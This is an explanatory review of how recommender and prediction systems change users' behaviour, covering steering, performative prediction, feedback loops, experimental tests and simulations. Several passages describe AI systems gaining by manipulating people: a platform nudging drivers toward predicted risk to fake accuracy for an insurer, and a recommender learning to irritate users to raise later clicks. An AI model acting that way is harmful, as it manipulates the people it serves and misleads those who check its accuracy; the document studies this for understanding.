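# How recommendation and prediction systems change what users do: mechanisms and evidence

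## How these systems change behaviour, and how the causes can be told apart

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Recommender systems pick the videos in a short-video feed, the products shown beside a purchase on Amazon, the films on a Netflix home page and the profiles on a dating site. The company that runs the system, called the provider, sets its objective, which is the measured quantity the system is meant to raise. Most objectives are some form of engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent.

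A prediction about people, unlike one about the weather, can change the outcome it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. A video service predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A prediction can also defeat itself, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty and drivers fill it by switching to it.

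When behaviour changes after a recommender is introduced, the change has several possible causes, and they matter for different reasons. A shop helps its customers by learning their tastes, but it may not help them by shifting their spending toward its highest-margin products.

### From recorded behaviour to a ranked list

X (2026), the social media company formerly called Twitter, has published the code for its "For You" feed and a description of how it works. When a user opens the feed, the software fetches their recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. It collects candidate posts from those accounts and from a search over everyone else's posts, then removes duplicates, old posts and anything from a blocked account. A transformer (the kind of neural network also used in chatbots) takes the engagement history and a candidate post and estimates the probability of each of fifteen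 actions, including liking the post, replying, reposting, lingering on it, and blocking or muting its author.

The software then adds the probabilities up, each multiplied by a weight:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. Posts with the highest scores go to the top, after some adjustment to keep one author from filling the screen. A separate module inserts the advertisements.

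The weights given to predicted actions can decide which post ranks higher. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −20. An irritating post with a 10 per cent chance of a like, 4 per cent of a reply and 0.2 per cent of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.26. A pleasant post with a 20 per cent chance of a like, 0.5 per cent of a reply and no chance of a block scores 0.225, so it ranks lower. If the provider cuts the weight of a reply from 5 to 2 and the predictions about the user stay the same, the scores become 0.14 and 0.21, and the pleasant post ranks higher.

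The system records what the user does next and uses that record for both the next request and the next round of training. Research repeatedly identifies two weaknesses in this record. First, people can only respond to what they saw, so only recommended items receive feedback (*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, 2025). Second, the record shows what people did but not why. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, observes that someone may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and that watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons.

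### The mechanisms

**Commercial steering** moves people toward options that earn the provider more than equally suitable alternatives. Steering means changing what people do, rather than finding out what they would do anyway. Commercial steering can work through ranking, prices, page design or the information shoppers see. *CAVEAT* (2026), a benchmark for AI shopping agents, counts all of these if they are visible in the marketplace, but excludes fraud such as fabricated reviews. The provider's gain need not come from the immediate sale. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that can lead a platform to recommend something different from what an independent adviser would, including sponsored placement, shifting demand to suit the platform's operations, and making users more dependent on its other services.

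**Conformity to prediction** is behaviour moving toward what the system predicted. It has two forms, which need different evidence. In the first, the system arranges the options so that the predicted behaviour becomes easier, and the user need not know about the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a clear example from lending. A bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which helps to cause the default. In the second form, the user believes the prediction and acts on it, as when a person reads "you two are a 90 per cent match" and behaves accordingly.

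One reason a recommender might push users toward its own predictions is that predictable people are easier to keep engaged. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an incentive that an engagement objective can create without anyone designing it.

**A side effect of the objective** is a change nobody sought that raises the measured quantity or comes with raising it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that maximises engagement by nudging users into a lengthy video series. Users keep watching because they have already put in so many hours, and their watch time looks the same as it would for a series they love. This category overlaps with conformity to prediction when a system pushes users toward predictability because predictability raises engagement.

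A **feedback loop** occurs when a provider retrains a system on behaviour that the system's own earlier output caused. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* separates loops that run through the training data from loops in which users modify their preferences in response to the suggestions. In the first kind, for example, a lender that sees repayment records only for the loans it granted keeps refusing the same applicants, although nothing about them has changed. Either kind of loop needs something to start it, such as a chance run of clicks, a promotion or a bad early guess, so a loop is better thought of as amplifying other causes than as an alternative to them.

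### The innocent explanation

An alternative explanation to all of these is that the system simply learned what the user already wanted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mathematically split a model's success into learning and steering, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice because a click looks the same whether the system correctly predicted it or caused it.

There is decent evidence that learning, or something close to it, accounts for much of what recommenders appear to do. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), an early study of Amazon, used sudden surges of traffic to particular products to estimate how many clicks on the recommendations beside them would have happened anyway. It found that the recommendations caused at most about a quarter of these clicks, even under generous assumptions. The rest were "convenience clicks" by shoppers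 who would have reached the product without the recommendation.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used automated accounts to separate the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices. Several bots replayed one real user's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same evidence about each. One bot then continued to watch what the real user had watched, while the others picked from the recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the rule-following bots watched videos that were less partisan than the real user's, and the gap was wider for heavy consumers of partisan content. The users' own choices therefore did more than the recommendations to keep partisan viewing high. However, earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that users had at the start, which the design takes as given.

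The most detailed accounting comes from Netflix. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, compared the chance that a user watches a title Netflix recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They divided the gap into parts:

- 51.3 per cent was selection. The people who got the recommendation were likelier to watch the title in any case.
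- 41.9 per cent was targeting. The recommendation moved these people more than it would have moved others.
- 6.8 per cent was exposure, the effect of recommending the title to just anyone.

Exposure tripled an average user's chance of watching, but the chance was very small to begin with and remained small. These figures come from a statistical model that accounts for a user's history, then treats the remaining variation in what Netflix displayed as effectively random. A separate randomised experiment gave some support to the model, whose predictions of how viewers substitute one type of title for another had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results. The researchers were all Netflix employees or contractors.

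Targeting is hard to classify. The recommendation changed what these people watched, but it may have served a taste they already had by showing them a film they would otherwise have missed. Good advice and good salesmanship both produce this pattern, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much users benefited. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether a preference shift took place, meaning a change in what people want and not only in what they see.

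### Three meanings of "the provider did not intend it"

Arguments about recommenders often depend on whether an effect went "beyond the provider's intent", a phrase people use for situations that have little in common.

Sometimes the provider wants an effect that the user never asked for, as is usually the case with commercial steering. The effect goes beyond what the user intended, but calling it unintended understates the provider's responsibility.

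Sometimes a provider wants to raise a metric but does not want the side effects. A feed that ranks posts by replies, for example, may fill with angry posts because they get replies. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to down-rank angry and clickbait content explicitly, which suggests that their ordinary ranking was promoting more of it than the companies wanted.

Sometimes an intervention has an effect that nobody wanted. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that late-night use went up when a short-video platform ran a campaign of celebrity videos telling people to go to bed.

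Researchers also speak of the intent of the system itself, which Carroll and colleagues distinguish from incentive. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has *intent*, in their sense, only if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. A system with limited data or insufficient training may not act on an incentive, so finding one in a recommender's design is a reason to look for the effect but does not prove that it exists.

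Outside observers can rarely see a provider's purposes. A product may be at the top of a page because it is relevant, because someone paid, or because the platform sells it. Franck and Peitz call the distance between a visible design choice and its objective an "inferential gap". Chapter II of the European Union's AI Act partly avoids this problem by covering certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The rule applies only if the technique is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely. According to Recital 29, the provider need not have intended significant harm, and ordinary lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative.

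### One figure, many explanations

Suppose a video service starts personalising its home page, and three months later cooking videos' share of its users' clicks has risen from 10 to 30 per cent. What caused the increase?

A first step is to separate what the service displayed from how people responded. Luo and colleagues do this by treating plays as recommendations multiplied by the fraction of them that users play. Suppose that cooking videos used to fill 10 per cent of the page and that users clicked on them about as readily as on anything else. Cooking's share of clicks could then rise to 30 per cent in at least three ways. The service could fill 30 per cent of the page with cooking while users remain as ready to click on it as before. The page could stay at 10 per cent cooking while users come to click on cooking videos nearly four times as readily as on the rest. Or both could change,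 with cooking filling 20 per cent of the page and users clicking on it about 1.7 times as readily as on the rest.

Knowing the route helps less than one might hope, because each has several possible causes. Here are accounts of the same 30 per cent:

- These users always liked cooking, and the old page, which showed everyone the same popular titles, had been hiding it from them. This is learning.
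- The service owns a cooking channel, or advertisers pay more to appear beside recipes, and the ranking favours cooking over other videos that would have suited the users as well.
- The system classed these users as cooks and crowded the alternatives off the page. They clicked on what was there, and the classification came true.
- The page carried the line "Because you love cooking". Some users took the service's word for it.
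- The objective was watch time, and recipe videos hold back the finished dish until the last ten seconds. People stayed to the end without much liking what they saw.
- A few extra clicks in the first week, possibly by accident, went into the training data. The next version of the model showed more cooking, which collected more clicks, and so on for three months.

A change in behaviour over three months may have nothing to do with the recommender. If the period ended in December, for example, the season could explain the change. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that a model causes from changes with an outside source, and a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the two. Randomly assigning users to a group with personalisation or a group without it removes the seasonal problem, because both groups go through the same season. Researchers must still decide what the group without personalisation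 gets instead. Carroll and colleagues list a random feed, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender, and no platform at all as options. Each gives a different baseline, and so a different size of effect.

Even a perfect randomised comparison would only establish that personalisation caused the rise. It would leave every item on that list standing.

### Tests that separate the causes

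What does separate them is changing one ingredient at a time.

Commercial steering can be tested by varying what an item earns the provider, holding its suitability for the user fixed, and checking whether the ranking changes. *CAVEAT* does this in simulated shops, keeping the catalogue, the prices and the best product for the user identical across conditions. It picks the favoured products at random, so hidden merit cannot explain their prominence. But the shoppers are AI agents, and the favoured set never includes the best product, so the benchmark measures how much damage steering does when interests conflict, not how often they conflict in real shops. On live platforms, outsiders have to rely on chance events. Chen and Tsai (2024), in *Steering via algorithmic recommendations*, compared Amazon's treatment of identical products before and after Amazon's own stock ran out. Suitability is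 the harder part of the test to control, because two sellers of the same kettle may still differ in delivery time, which shoppers have good reason to care about. A ranking that follows profit also shows only that the system pushes users towards profitable items. Testing whether users respond requires measuring what they buy.

Researchers can test whether people adopt a prediction by randomising the prediction they see while keeping their options the same. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) reports that the dating site OkCupid told pairs with a calculated match of 30 per cent that their match was 90 per cent. These people sent more first messages and were more likely to reach four messages, the site's threshold for a real conversation. The site also told good matches that they were bad ones. Only the displayed number changed, so better matching cannot explain the result. Rudder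 concludes that the suggestion made people like each other, but the data don't establish this, because four messages may only mean that two people trusted the site enough to give each other a chance.

Most feeds don't show users a number, so researchers can't randomise one to test whether the system pushes people toward its predictions. They can freeze the model instead. A frozen model cannot learn, so if its predictions improve while users receive its recommendations, the users' behaviour has moved toward the predictions. In the cooking example, suppose the model predicts that a group of users will give cooking 30 per cent of their clicks, when at present they give it 10. Researchers switch on the recommendations and the share rises to 30, which removes the 20-point error without any change in the model. If the share falls back to 10 when they switch the recommendations off, the error returns,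 which indicates that the recommendations were pushing users toward the prediction. If the share stays at 30, something in the users has lasted, perhaps a habit, a change in preference, or the discovery of a taste they had all along.

A model like the one behind X's feed takes the user's recent history as input, so its predictions keep adapting to the user even when nobody retrains it. To hold the predictions fixed, the experimenter has to store them in advance or freeze the history as well as the model. The experiment also needs a comparison group, because people's behaviour can become more regular for reasons unrelated to the model.

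In a laboratory experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) had people play five rounds of a choice game against a supposed AI predictor that gave each player the same prediction every round. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, only because the players changed their choices. Why they changed is less certain, because the rise came among players whose predicted choice also paid better against that fixed prediction, and some of them may just have learned which choice paid more.

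To test whether a change is a side effect of a system's objective, researchers can change the objective while keeping the same users and the same pool of items. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with an exploratory ranking based on what users said they wanted to see. The exploratory ranking contained a smaller share of posts expressing animosity toward political opponents. Because the users and the supply of posts were the same, the difference came from what each ranking rewarded. If both rankings had contained as much animosity, that would have pointed to the users or the people writing the posts instead. The comparison does not show whether Twitter considered the effect acceptable.

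Researchers can test for a feedback loop by removing the intervention and checking whether its effect persists, as the effect of the bedtime videos did in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. Either the model or the users could be sustaining the effect. One way to find out which is to restore the old model for a random half of the users. If the effect disappears in that half, the model's training data was sustaining it, whereas if it persists, the users themselves have changed.

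The explanation that the system has learned users' existing tastes needs its own test, or it will be accepted by default whenever tests of the other explanations come back negative. Researchers can have the system predict the choices of users who have never had the personalised page, based on their earlier behaviour, and then show them a page with plenty of cooking on it, in random order and without labels. If the system has found an existing taste, the users it identified as cooks should choose cooking about as often as it predicted. Researchers can also show this page to users who have had three months of personalised recommendations. If they choose cooking much more often than comparable newcomers, the recommendations have changed the users as well as what appears on their screens.

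Several of these tests can come out positive for the same system.

| Mechanism | Test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Offer the items unranked and unlabelled to users who never had personalisation | They pass over what the system predicted they would choose |
| Commercial steering | Vary an item's profit; hold its suitability fixed | The ranking stays the same when profit changes |
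| Conformity, pushed by the system | Freeze the model and its inputs; switch its recommendations on, then off | Error does not fall while they are on, or falls just as much in a comparison group |
| Conformity, adopted by the user | Randomise the displayed prediction; hold the options fixed | People choose the same whatever prediction they see |
| Side effect of the objective | Change the objective; keep the users and the pool of items | The effect is as large under the new objective |
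| Feedback loop | Remove the intervention; restore the old model for a random half of users | The effect ends with the intervention, or lasts equally under both models |

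## Mathematical models of predictions that alter their own outcomes

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statisticians could not predict the course of the economy, as they hoped to. A forecast published with enough authority changes what people buy, sell and invest, and so changes the outcome it was meant to predict. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Morgenstern thought this problem affected social predictions in general. He also noticed that the size of the problem depends on whether one forecaster has a monopoly or several compete.

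Two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections, showed that under certain conditions a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Suppose a forecaster knows how people will react to any number she publishes, and let R(x) be the outcome that follows a published forecast of x. She needs an x for which R(x) = x. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, its graph runs unbroken from the left edge of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. Suppose, for example, that a published forecast of x per cent for a candidate leads to a vote of 40 + 0.2x per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent is wrong because it produces a vote of 52 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent produces a vote of 50 per cent.

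The argument requires that small changes in the forecast never cause a sudden jump in the outcome. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the argument proves a self-consistent forecast exists but does not give the forecaster an efficient way to find it. It also does not establish whether a forecast that comes true is a good one to publish.

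### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. Standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever the model predicts. The paper replaces that source with a *distribution map*, D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the pattern of characteristics and behaviour among users once the provider deploys that model. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that result from its own deployment.

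A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on the data produced by the first model's deployment, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data its own deployment would produce.

A provider can check for stability by collecting fresh data, fitting a new model and seeing whether it predicts better than the old one. Checking for optimality is much harder, because the provider must know how people would behave under models it has never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts them.

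The distribution map represents a change in behaviour but not its cause. The map can be exactly the same whether a feed makes an item easier to click or users believe a label saying they will like it. The basic version of the theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same behaviour, no matter what users saw before. This rules out a lasting preference shift, although later versions let behaviour depend on the whole history of deployed models.

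### A worked example

A simple example is a model that predicts a single number t, the chance that a user clicks on a particular item. The service displays the item more prominently when the prediction is higher, so the true chance of a click is 0.2 + 0.6t. A fifth of users still find the item and click if the model predicts 0, and four-fifths do if it predicts 1.

The provider starts with a prediction of 0 and sees 20 per cent of users click, so it retrains the model to predict 0.2. Now 32 per cent click, so the next model predicts 0.32, and the one after that predicts 0.392. Each round closes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.5. The process settles there because a prediction of 0.5 produces a click rate of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

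The model's prediction of 0.5 matches the share of users who click, but its squared error is higher than that of a prediction of 0 or 1. Squared error here is the average squared difference between the prediction and each user's outcome, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. A prediction of 0.5 misses every user by 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. When the model predicts 0, 80 per cent of users don't click, so the prediction is exactly right for them and off by 1 for the rest, which gives 0.20. A prediction of 1 also gives 0.20.

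| Prediction | Share who click | Error from the spread of behaviour | Error from missing the average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

For any prediction t, the total expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.2t − 0.2t². This curve peaks at t = 0.5, so the stable model has the highest error of any prediction between 0 and 1. The extreme predictions miss the average by 20 percentage points, but they also make users behave more alike, which reduces the error by more than the miss adds. A provider that cared only about squared error would therefore do best to push its users toward one extreme.

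The founding paper had already shown that performative risk can have this humped shape even when retraining converges. Perdomo gives a starker case, in which people do almost exactly what the model predicts. A forecaster who matches predictions to outcomes ends up predicting close to one half, with an error of about 0.25, while predicting 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01. He credits Miller and colleagues with a similar result in 2021. His forecaster passes very demanding tests of calibration (agreement between predicted and actual frequencies) across many different groupings of people. Someone who examined only the resulting data could conclude that the forecaster was excellent and had no influence on anyone.

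The result in this example depends on how strongly users respond to the prediction. If the chance of a click were 0.3 + 0.4t, retraining would still settle at 0.5 with an error of 0.25, but predicting 0 or 1 would give an error of 0.30, so the stable model would be the best available. In examples that are symmetrical about 0.5, as this one is, predicting 0 or 1 gives a lower error than the stable model only when the coefficient on t exceeds 0.5.

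The example also depends on the prediction being self-fulfilling. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models in which a high estimate of a patient's readmission risk triggers follow-up care, which may prevent the readmission. If the chance of readmission were 0.8 − 0.6t, where t is the prediction, retraining would make predictions swing back and forth (0, 0.8, 0.32, 0.608) and again settle at 0.5. Predicting 0 or 1 would now give an error of 0.80, because each prediction would make the opposite outcome more likely.

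Maximising accuracy and maximising clicks can require different predictions. Suppose the item has less appeal, and the chance of a click is 0.1 + 0.6t, where t is the predicted chance. The stable prediction is 0.25, with an expected squared error of about 0.19. Predicting 0 cuts the error to 0.10, so a provider that wanted accuracy would do that, and only 10 per cent of users would click. If the provider wanted clicks, it would predict 1 despite an error of 0.30, because 70 per cent of users would then click. Making users more predictable can therefore reduce engagement, and evidence that a provider maximises one is not evidence that it maximises the other.

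### Splitting the error into learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split between learning and steering is a piece of bookkeeping about performative risk. Call the model now in use the old model, and consider replacing it with a new one:

error of the new model once in use = its error on today's data + the change in its error when it alters the data

Ordinary machine learning reduces the first term, and this is called learning. Reducing the second is called steering. In the first click example, if the old model predicts 0.5, half of users click today. A new model that predicts 1 has an error of 0.50 on today's data, twice that of the old model. Once the new model is in use, 80 per cent of users click and its error falls to 0.20. The steering term is the change in the new model's error, 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30.

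Retraining alone would never find this improvement, because each round picks the model that best fits the data already collected, and a prediction of 1 fits those data badly. Testing new models only on past records would rule it out for the same reason. To find it, the provider has to test models on live users or know in advance how users respond. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows that if a model's effect on outcomes is linear and known, a provider can use data gathered before the model's deployment to estimate its performative risk without bias. A firm that had measured the 0.6 in an earlier experiment could therefore calculate the 0.20 without deploying the new model.

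Ordinary logs may not be enough to find that 0.6. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one approach: record each prediction and use it as an input when modelling what the person did. This requires similar people who received different predictions. If the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of a person's characteristics, there may be no such people, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the characteristics. Adding some randomness to the predictions fixes this problem.

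The split also depends on the old model. If the old model had predicted 0, only a fifth of users would be clicking today. The new model's error on today's data would then be 0.80 and the steering term −0.60, which add up to the same final error of 0.20. So the share of a system's accuracy that comes from steering is meaningful only relative to the system it replaced. A provider's gain from steering is limited by its performative power, which is the largest average change in users' behaviour that it can cause by changing its algorithm.

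As with the targeting effect at Netflix, a large steering term does not mean that users lost out.

### When retraining settles down

In the click example, retraining converged because the response was not too strong. The general condition from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues uses three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, says how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
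- β, the *smoothness*, says how strongly a change in the data or the parameters can alter the slope of the error, which is what tells training where to go next.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, says how sharply the error curves upward around the best-fitting model.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error on a single number, β equals γ, so the factor in the click example is 0.6, which matches the sequence of predictions.

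The theorem fails if one drops any of its assumptions. Suppose that users watch a video for 1 + 1.2t minutes when the model predicts t minutes. If the first model predicts 0 minutes, the next four predict 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the predictions keep growing without limit. Real viewers have limited time, so the response must flatten somewhere, but one could not tell where from a straight line fitted to the early rounds.

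The same paper proves that stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how much the error can change when an outcome changes. In the click example, L is 1 and the bound is 0.6. Every prediction between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the stable one, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them.

When a small change in predictions can make outcomes jump, there may be no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. A model trained on outcomes of 1 predicts 1, which makes the outcomes 0. The next model then predicts 0, which makes the outcomes 1 again, and the cycle repeats. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that jumps can arise whenever decision-makers act on a cutoff. Schools do this when they give extra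 help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. Feeds also have cutoffs, since a post either appears on the first screen or doesn't.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the provider choose at random among several models. In the example with the jump, the provider could predict exactly one half on half the days and slightly less on the others. The outcomes would then be an equal mixture of 0s and 1s, and no fixed prediction would be more than slightly better than one half. Their theorem covers any response, however strong or abrupt. If a learning method's average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, choosing at random among the models it produced gives a stable mixture, up to an error that shrinks with time. Gradient descent, the standard way of training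 models in small steps, has this property under suitable conditions. Farina and Perdomo suggest that this helps explain why common training methods don't cause runaway loops.

Randomising matters because a single stable model can be very hard to compute. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-complete when the response is strong, even if it is smooth. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Stability does not make a model better for users, or even more accurate. Perdomo's forecaster with the worst possible error was stable, and it was also a random mixture.

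### Does a feedback loop forget how it started?

A common worry about feedback loops is that they turn small accidents into lasting patterns. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives reasons to expect the opposite in some systems. He assumes that the average outcome for each item has two parts:

average outcome = stable signal + β × prediction

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. In his example, the outcome is watch time and the signal might be a video's quality. Here β is the strength of the feedback and is unrelated to the smoothness above. The click example fits the formula with a signal of 0.2 and a β of 0.6.

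When the feedback β is between 0 and 1, retraining converges to the signal divided by 1 − β. For the clicks, this is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, or 2.5 times the signal. The limit does not depend on the first prediction. Retraining raised the prediction from 0 to 0.5, and it would also have lowered it to 0.5 if a lucky week had made the first prediction 0.9.

To correct for stronger feedback, Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, known as regularisation. This normally stops a model from fitting noise, but here it damps the feedback loop. In the watch-time example with feedback of 1.2, a penalty of 0.7 makes each new prediction equal to the observed average divided by 1.7. The prediction settles at 2 minutes for a video with a signal of 1 minute, and at 4 minutes for one with a signal of 2 minutes. Both predictions are too low, since viewers actually watch for 3.4 and 6.8 minutes, but the videos are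 ranked in the right order. Hardt concludes that even if clicks depend 90 per cent on display ranking and 10 per cent on item quality, repeated retraining will eventually rank items by quality.

That conclusion requires the feedback to have the same strength for every item. Hardt's extension shows that the stable model can otherwise depart from the signal. Suppose one video has a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 0.6, while a better one has a signal of 0.3 and feedback of 0.2, perhaps because its thumbnail gains little from a prominent position. They settle at 0.5 and 0.375, so the worse video ranks first.

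The theory also assumes that the system keeps showing every type of item at least occasionally. Real recommenders stop showing some types, and then they collect no data that could correct the mistake if they were wrong to drop them. The stable signal also need not be quality. A misleading headline attracts clicks wherever it appears on the page, so retraining would preserve its appeal as part of the signal.

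The most useful result for an investigator may be a way to measure feedback from three successive versions of a model. In the click example, the first three predictions are 0, 0.2 and 0.32. The predictions rise by 0.20 and then by 0.12, and the ratio of the second change to the first, 0.6, is the strength of the feedback. Subtracting the feedback from an observed outcome then gives the signal. This method doesn't require a randomised experiment, but it does require that nothing else changes the outcomes between versions. If users' interest in cooking rises in December regardless of the predictions, the ratio mixes the seasonal change with the feedback, and Hardt shows that it no longer identifies either without further assumptions.

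### Predicting behaviour and then pushing people toward the prediction

In the models so far, the provider influences people through its choice of model. Shmueli and Tafti (2023), in *How “improve” prediction using behavior modification*, consider a provider that keeps its predictions fixed and works on the people instead. They illustrate this with a fictitious company, a ride-sharing or social media platform that wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurer. The two sides agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The platform then proceeds as follows:

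1. It takes a prediction model that it has already trained.
2. It selects a sample of drivers and predicts how much each will use the app seven days later. It can give the insurer these predictions immediately.
3. During the week, it varies the number, type and delivery of notifications to bring each driver's use closer to the prediction.
4. At the end of the week, it compares predictions with behaviour and shows the insurer how small the error is.

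The third step could use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions raise its score. Here the score would measure how close the outcome was to the prediction. The platform would give drivers with a high predicted risk more distractions at the wheel, creating the dangerous drivers that the insurer was paying to avoid.

Shmueli and Tafti break down the expected squared error for people with given characteristics:

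error = noise + (effect of the push + bias)² + variance

*Noise* is how much behaviour varies among people with the same input data. *Variance* is how much the predictions would change if the platform trained the model on a different sample. *Bias* must be defined as average behaviour without the push minus the average prediction for the signs to be correct. A bias of −3 means that, without the push, drivers would on average use the app 3 units less than the model predicts.

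If the noise is 4, the bias −3 and the variance 1, the error with no push is 4 + (−3)² + 1 = 14. A push that raises drivers' app use by 3 units cancels the bias and reduces the error to 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. A push of 7 changes the bias to 4 and raises the error to 4 + 4² + 1 = 21. Any push between 0 and 6 reduces the error, if the noise stays the same.

Notifications may well change the noise. If they make drivers behave more alike, the error falls further. A push can help an unbiased model only by reducing noise in this way. If drivers react to notifications in very different ways, the noise rises, and with a push of 3, noise above 13 would cancel the whole gain. The click example also works through noise. Its extreme predictions introduced a bias, but they reduced the error overall by making users more uniform.

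The formula probably understates how much a platform could reduce its prediction error by steering each driver toward the model's prediction for that driver. It adds the full variance of the predictions, which assumes that drivers' behaviour is unrelated to the model's random errors. Steering drivers individually would shift their behaviour in the same direction as those errors, which would cancel some of the variance.

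Suppose the insurer sees the error of 5, buys the scores and uses them for other drivers, whom the platform does not push. Because the platform never improved the model, these drivers still use the app 3 units less than predicted, and the error is 14 again. The original sample's error would also return to 14 once the notifications went back to normal, unless the week had changed the drivers' habits. To get the accuracy it saw in the demonstration, the insurer would also have to pay the platform to push the new drivers.

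*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) studies this gap between a sample and the wider population in general. The more predictions change the data, the harder it is to generalize from those data to other people. In the worst case, people in the sample move toward their predictions while people in the population move away from theirs. The insurer's case is less extreme because the other drivers did not change, but its sample is misleading in the same way.

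The insurer would struggle to detect the push. Shmueli and Tafti note that an ordinary A/B test, which splits users at random and compares the two halves, would put pushed drivers in both halves, so the effect of the push would cancel out. The insurer also cannot calculate the error of 14 from the error of 5 without knowing the bias, the size of the push, and the noise with and without it. The test with stored predictions and a comparison group would expose the push, because an error of 14 among drivers left alone and 5 among the rest would be hard to explain otherwise.

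Shmueli and Tafti expect platforms to use this strategy because accurate predictions are worth money and platforms already have the tools to influence users. But they present it only as a possibility, using a made-up example of drivers and a sale, and give no evidence that any firm has done it.

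## Simulations of recommenders that learn to change their users

The company in Shmueli and Tafti's example decided to push its drivers toward its predictions. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that recommender systems could arrive at a similar strategy without anyone deciding on it. He thought that a better way to maximise clicks than finding items users already like is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it is easier to choose items that a predictable user will click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a system of this kind would be rewarded for making its users more extreme.

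A recommender can learn to change its users only if some kinds of user click more than others and recommendations can turn one kind into another. The training method must also credit a recommendation for clicks that come much later, and it needs enough data to detect the connection. Making users more predictable helps the recommender only when it increases clicks, and in the earlier click models it can also reduce them.

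Simulations can test the part of Russell's argument about training but not the part about people, because whoever writes a simulation decides how the simulated users respond.

### Why the time horizon matters

In reinforcement learning, the software observes a state (for a feed, the user's recent history), takes an action (a recommendation) and receives a reward (perhaps a click). Over many attempts, it learns which actions lead to the most total reward. A number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a click ten recommendations from now counts for about a third as much as a click now. At 0, only the next click counts, and researchers call such a system myopic.

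In an invented example, a left-leaning user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Each right-wing post also irritates the user, which raises the chance of a click on later left-wing posts by 5 percentage points, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. A myopic system that knows these figures recommends only left-wing posts and gets an average of 12 clicks from 30 posts. A system that maximises the total over all 30 posts does better by starting with seven right-wing posts. On average, those seven get 0.7 clicks and the 23 left-wing posts that follow get 17.25, for a total of about 18.

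The incentive to change the user depends on how many posts the system maximizes clicks over. Over ten posts, the best plan includes two right-wing posts and gains a fifth of a click, but over five posts, irritating the user with them isn't worthwhile.

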